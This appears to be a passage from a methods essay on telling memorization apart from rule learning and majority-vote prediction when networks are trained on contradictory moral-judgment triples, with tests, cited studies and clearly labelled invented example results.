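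The clean control shows whether the network can learn the linking rule from this many triples at all. Krestnikov ran a similar check by training networks on mathematics with no false rule in the data. A network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability, but one with 3.5 million gave it only 64.1%. Without that check, the small network's low scores on contradictory data would have looked like an effect of the contradictions.

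The researcher also needs held-out cases of two kinds. In *conflict cases*, most judges accept each premise, but most reject the conclusion. In *consistent cases*, the majority verdicts obey the rule, and in about half of these the majority should say yes to all three questions. Sorting the cases takes many votes, because a share estimated from 100 judges has a standard error of up to five percentage points. It therefore makes sense to drop cases where any share is within five points of one half. The three majorities in a conflict case average at most two thirds, so the researcher can't choose conflict cases with lopsided votes on all three questions instead.

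For each training set, the researcher trains about 20 networks from different random starts. It would be sensible to try the whole procedure on modular addition first, because the researcher would know which outcome the tests should find. On that task, Doshi and colleagues produced memorization by training without weight decay, and settlement by training with strong weight decay.

### Recall and held-out cases

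The simplest test is to query each main network on the 100 contradictory triples it trained on. If it answers yes, yes, no to nearly all of them, it has not resolved the contradictions. If it gives consistent answers to nearly all of them, it has resolved them, and the researcher can record which label it reversed in each triple. This test does not distinguish memorization from majority prediction, since both reproduce the labels.

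Held-out cases distinguish the outcomes. A network that learned the rule and memorized the exceptions should apply the rule to conflict cases and answer that the person acted wrongly. A network that predicts majorities should answer yes, yes, no to conflict cases and follow the rule elsewhere. An incoherent mixture should break the rule in both conflict cases and other cases. Even the clean control, a network trained on consistent labels, will make some mistakes on new cases, so it serves as the baseline.

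The form of each violation also helps show which outcome occurred. Of the eight possible sets of answers to a triple, four break the rule: yes, yes, no; yes, no, yes; no, yes, yes; and no, no, yes. Only the first can come from a majority of consistent judges. If a network produces the other three about as often, even in conflict cases, it is probably making errors rather than predicting votes.

A count of violations needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy, because a network that outputs "no" for every question never breaks the rule but has learned nothing about it. The held-out set therefore needs cases where the majority says yes to all three questions.

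### Rewording the trained cases

Du and colleagues suggest that a network that has memorized a case may return to the rule's answer when the case is reworded. A network that predicts the majority's verdict should keep its original answer, because the new wording does not change how people would vote.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a score. They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. The score for a set of puzzles is

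accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change)

The memorization score is the fraction of all puzzles that the model solves in the original form but not in the changed one. For moral verdicts, "solves" would mean "reproduces the labels". If a network reproduces the labels of 96 out of 100 contradictory triples, and still reproduces 34 of those after rewording, its score is 0.62. A network that settled the contradictions might reproduce 3, and 2 of those after rewording, for a score of 0.01. A low score is therefore evidence against memorization only if the network reproduced the labels before rewording.

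Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on such puzzles and then altered the puzzles. Some changes affected only the language, such as new names or a new order of statements. Others replaced part of a statement, which changed the solution. The models' memorization scores were higher for this second kind of change, reaching about 50% on puzzles with eight people. A test that only rewords the cases could therefore miss some memorization. In the moral version, the researcher might add that the stranger had already refused help and see whether the network repeats the old verdict. People would have to vote again on the changed case, because a program can't compute the new verdict as it can the new solution to a puzzle.

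Some rewordings also measure something other than memorization. When Xie and colleagues defined knights as liars, the models solved almost none of the puzzles, possibly because the models associate knights with honesty. Similarly, replacing "walked past" with "abandoned" could change a verdict because "abandoned" sounds like an accusation.

Milder and stronger rewordings are both useful. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests exam questions in two reworded versions, one paraphrased and one that also describes the key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. In the example of the man who did not help, the indirect version might replace "a stranger in trouble" with "someone he had never met, whose car was in a ditch".

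The consistent triples need to be reworded in the same way as the contradictory ones. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that paraphrasing standard benchmark questions lowered the accuracy of two ordinary language models. The test is therefore whether rewording changes more verdicts on contradictory triples than on consistent ones. If it changes many of both, the network is more likely an incoherent mixture.

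Memorized material can also survive rewording, so a model that gives the same verdict on a reworded case may still be repeating a memorized one. *Hubble* (2025) describes language models trained with test material deliberately inserted into their data. In one multiple-choice test, a model that had learned reworded biographies still identified personal details 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that had learned the originals.

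### Retraining without one label

The most direct test of memorization is to leave a label out of training and see whether the network predicts it anyway. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use a score based on this idea:

memorization score = P(network gives the label | trained with it) − P(network gives the label | trained without it)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and other chance details. Suppose the researcher trains 100 networks with the label "he did not act wrongly" and 100 without it, and keeps the labels on both premises in all 200. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

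| What happened to the label | Give it after training with it | Give it after training without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network memorized it | 99 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The network predicted it as a majority verdict | 97 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 0.06 |
| The network overrode it | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.02 |

In the top row, the rest of the data leads the networks to condemn the man, and only the label makes them excuse him. In the middle row, the networks can work out from the other cases that most people would excuse him. The middle and bottom rows have almost the same score, so the researcher has to report both probabilities as well as the difference.

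If the label appears in several wordings, the researcher must remove all of them. Otherwise the network could learn the label from the wordings that remain, and the score would be misleadingly low.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score really measures generalization, because it depends on whether the rest of the training set predicts the label. That may be a problem for other uses, but here the researcher wants to know whether the rest of the set predicts the label.

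The clean control's training data leave out all 100 contradictory triples. If networks predict a missing contradictory label when trained with the other 99 contradictory triples, but not when trained with none, they must have learned from those triples what contradictory cases look like. If the clean control also predicts the contradiction, networks can predict it from consistent cases alone, perhaps by estimating the support for each answer separately.

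Scoring just the 100 contradictory conclusions by retraining for each label would take 5,050 runs, with 50 networks for each omitted label and 50 trained on everything. Feldman and Zhang instead train each network on a random 70% of the examples. Every label is then present in about 70% of the runs and absent from the rest, so the same networks can be used to score every label. By their error bound, 500 networks would be enough for a standard error below 0.1. The scores describe networks trained on 70% of the data, which may learn the rule less well than those trained on all of it.

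The same batch can show where a contradiction on a held-out case came from. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training example on a test example as they define the memorization score, but use the probability of a correct answer to the test example. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, 1,462 test images depended strongly on memorized training images, and 1,298 of these depended on just one. In many of these pairs, the two images looked very similar. If a network contradicts itself about a held-out case only when one particular triple is in the training data, it probably copied the verdict from that triple. If the contradiction remains whichever single triple is removed, that is better evidence that the network learned how people vote.

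### Cheaper estimates of memorization

Refitting only a network's last layer for each subset, after training the network once on all the data, can miss most of the high-scoring examples. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, this shortcut made training 720 times faster but found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already adapted to the labels that the researchers were trying to leave out. Fine-tuning a language model would have the same problem if its internal features had already been trained on the moral labels.

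Newer methods estimate the score from a single training run. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up an example's loss over all of training, so examples that the network learns late get a high total. This takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for Feldman and Zhang's score, and its correlation with that score was 0.79 on the CIFAR-100 image set and 0.64 on ImageNet. Among only the most memorized examples, however, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.21, so the method is good at finding labels that a network probably memorized but poor at ranking them.

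Later work by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, tracks how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input, which they report is about ten times faster still. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the point in training after which the network always gets an example right. This measure had a correlation of 0.81 with Feldman and Zhang's estimates. The closest case to a model like Delphi is a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. For these models, *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) stops training early and looks for examples whose labels do not fit the model's internal representation of them.

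Two problems affect these shortcuts when the labels contradict a rule. A label that the network overrides has a high loss throughout training, so its total loss looks like that of a memorized label, even though the network never learned it. Researchers should therefore apply the method only to labels that the finished network reproduces. The estimates also assume that networks learn memorized labels late, but Liu and Lu observed the opposite order early in training on arithmetic. The opposite order also appeared with handwritten digits when every training step used the whole dataset. In arithmetic, the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Checking any shortcut against full retraining on a few dozen triples would be safest.

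### Agreement between networks

Networks that learn the same pattern should give similar answers to new cases even if they start from different random weights. There is no reason to expect this of networks that only store labels. Attri and Guth (2026) tested this in *Memorization in image classification* by training 20 networks on correctly labelled photographs and 20 on the same photographs with random labels. The networks trained on correct labels largely agreed on both training images and new ones. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on.

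Attri and Guth measure disagreement as the uncertainty of the networks' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Suppose half the networks give a probability of 1 that the man acted wrongly and half give 0. The average prediction is 0.5, which is as uncertain as possible, but each network is certain, so disagreement is at its maximum. If every network gives 0.5, disagreement is zero. The measure therefore distinguishes cases where each network is uncertain from cases where the networks have learned different things. This distinction is important because conflict cases are always contested.

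On conflict cases, networks that predict majorities should all classify the act as not wrong, while networks that learned the rule and memorized the exceptions should all classify it as wrong. If each network contradicts itself on different held-out cases, the contradictions are more likely to be learning errors. Networks that resolved the contradictions in the training data may all follow the rule but reject different labels to do so, which would show that the data do not determine which label to reject.

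Agreement between fine-tuned language models is weaker evidence if they all start from the same pretrained weights, because they may agree due to what the original model had already learned. Fine-tuning several different language models would be a better test.

### Looking inside the network

The logit lens and linear probes can show whether a network computes one verdict and outputs another. A researcher can train a probe on consistent triples to read "acted wrongly" from a middle layer, then apply it to the contradictory ones. If the network memorized exceptions the way Du and colleagues observed, the probe should find "acted wrongly" in the middle layers even though the final answer is "did not act wrongly".

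But a network that predicts majorities could produce the same result. In consistent triples, people act wrongly exactly when both premises hold, so the probe may learn to detect two accepted premises instead of a verdict. A majority predictor also needs to represent the premises, because it has to answer questions about them. The probe would then indicate a verdict even though the network had not computed one.

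Removing the information, as Du and colleagues did with the intermediate person, shows whether the network uses it. They also removed a random direction from the network's internal numbers to see how much damage any removal would do. They point out that removing the information is meaningful only where the probe was accurate beforehand. If removing the premises changes the verdict on the man's conduct much more than a random removal does, the network relies on the premises. Memorization and majority prediction could both use the premises, so this test can't distinguish them. Looking inside the network is therefore more useful for explaining an outcome than for identifying it.

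### What each outcome predicts

The table includes a fifth possibility, a network that stores every label without learning any rule. It recalls every label perfectly, like a network that learned the rule and memorized the exceptions, but it fails on new cases.

| Test | Memorized exceptions plus rule | Settlement | Majority prediction | Incoherent mixture | Stored labels, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
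| Reproduces contradictory training labels | nearly all | few | nearly all | some, depending on wording | nearly all |
| Breaks the rule on conflict cases | rarely | rarely | often | often | often |
| Breaks the rule on consistent cases | rarely | rarely | rarely | often | often |
| Rewording changes verdicts | mainly on contradictory triples | rarely | rarely | on all kinds of triple | on all kinds of triple |
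| Memorization score of contradictory labels | high | low, because the network rejects at least one | low, because other cases predict them | no fixed pattern | high unless guessing gives the same answer |
| Networks agree on new cases | yes | yes | yes | varies | no, apart from shared guesses |
| Verdict required by the rule is readable inside | yes, then overwritten | yes, and usually output | possibly | varies | no |

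Settlement and memorized exceptions differ mainly in recall, and majority prediction differs from both on conflict cases. The incoherent mixture is the hardest to identify because it produces no distinctive result. With a language model, the researcher can check whether adding one judge's opinion to the prompt shifts the verdicts, as it should if the model has learned a mixture of authors.

### An example with 1,000 triples

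Suppose the researcher trains networks on the three sets and tests them on 200 conflict cases and 200 consistent cases, 100 of which have the majority verdicts yes, yes, yes. The results in this example are invented and describe a typical network of each kind.

| Invented result | Main set | Clean control | Flipped control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory training triples reproduced | 97 of 100 | none in training | 96 of 100 |
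| Of those, still reproduced after rewording | 74 | none in training | 34 |
| Conflict cases answered yes, yes, no | 124 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| Consistent cases that break the rule | 14 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Yes, yes, yes cases answered correctly | 88 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

The clean control learned the rule, so the task is not too hard for the network. The main network reproduces 97 of the contradictions, so it did not resolve them. The flipped control's recall is almost identical to the main network's, so recall alone could not show whether the main network memorized its contradictory labels.

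On conflict cases, the main network contradicts itself 62% of the time, compared with 9% for the clean control and 12% for the flipped control. All three networks rarely break the rule on consistent cases. The main network must therefore have learned something about which descriptions lead to contradictory votes. If it had contradicted itself on only 10% of conflict cases, the same recall would have been evidence of memorization.

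The rewording scores fit this explanation. On the contradictory triples, the score is (97 − 74)/100, or 0.23, for the main network and (96 − 34)/100, or 0.62, for the flipped control.

The researcher then trains 500 more networks on random 70% subsets of the main set to see what happened to each contradictory conclusion. For 66 of the 100 triples, the networks usually give the label "did not act wrongly" whether or not it was in their training data, so they predicted the contradiction. For 31, they give the label only if it was in their training data, so they memorized it. For the other 3, they rarely give the label even if they were trained on it, so they overrode it. The 66% is close to the 62% on held-out conflict cases, as expected if the networks treat a case left out of training like any other new case.

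### What can mislead

A network that never learned the rule can look like a perfect majority predictor. In the main set, 60% of the labels are yes for each premise, but only 30% are yes for the conclusion. A network that ignores the descriptions and outputs these frequencies answers yes, yes, no every time, so it reproduces all 100 contradictory triples and matches the prediction in every conflict case. It would give the same answers if trained on the clean control's data, where the frequencies are 60%, 60% and 40%, even though no triple in that data is contradictory. Only the consistent cases show that the network isn't a majority predictor, because it breaks the rule there too.

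The imbalance also affects memorization scores. If a contradictory label is left out of training, a network that has learned no rule may still predict "did not act wrongly" because that answer is more common, which gives the label a low score. The researcher can check the scores for the conclusions of the yes, yes, yes triples. A network that learned the rule predicts those conclusions without training on them, so their scores should be low, whereas a network that defaults to the common answer gets them wrong unless it has memorized them.

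A network that answers new cases poorly may still contain some trace of the rule, as Liu and Lu's filtered networks showed. Tests on held-out cases show which function the network computes, which is what matters to someone who relies on its verdicts, but they do not show everything it learned.

Rounding a network's probabilities to yes-or-no verdicts can make coherent probabilities look contradictory. Suppose the network gives 0.62 and 0.64 to the premises of a conflict case and 0.40 to the conclusion. These round to yes, yes and no, but they are coherent, because the conclusion needs only 0.62 + 0.64 − 1, or 0.26. They may reflect fairly accurately how divided people are. If the network instead gives 0.97, 0.95 and 0.06, the verdicts are the same but the probabilities are incoherent, because the conclusion would need at least 0.92. Researchers should count these two kinds of case separately,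 and should not use Betz and Richardson's stricter transitivity measure for either.

Averages can also hide differences in how one network treats different cases. In the invented example, the mean memorization score might be about 0.3, which would suggest that the network partly memorized each contradiction, even though most labels would score near 0 and most of the others near 1. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* notes that Feldman and Zhang's scores for real images form two such clusters. It is therefore better to plot the scores of individual labels and compare them across topics and sizes of majority. For example, a network might predict contradictions about broken promises, where the descriptions make clear what divides people, but memorize those about failures to help, where the descriptions omit it.
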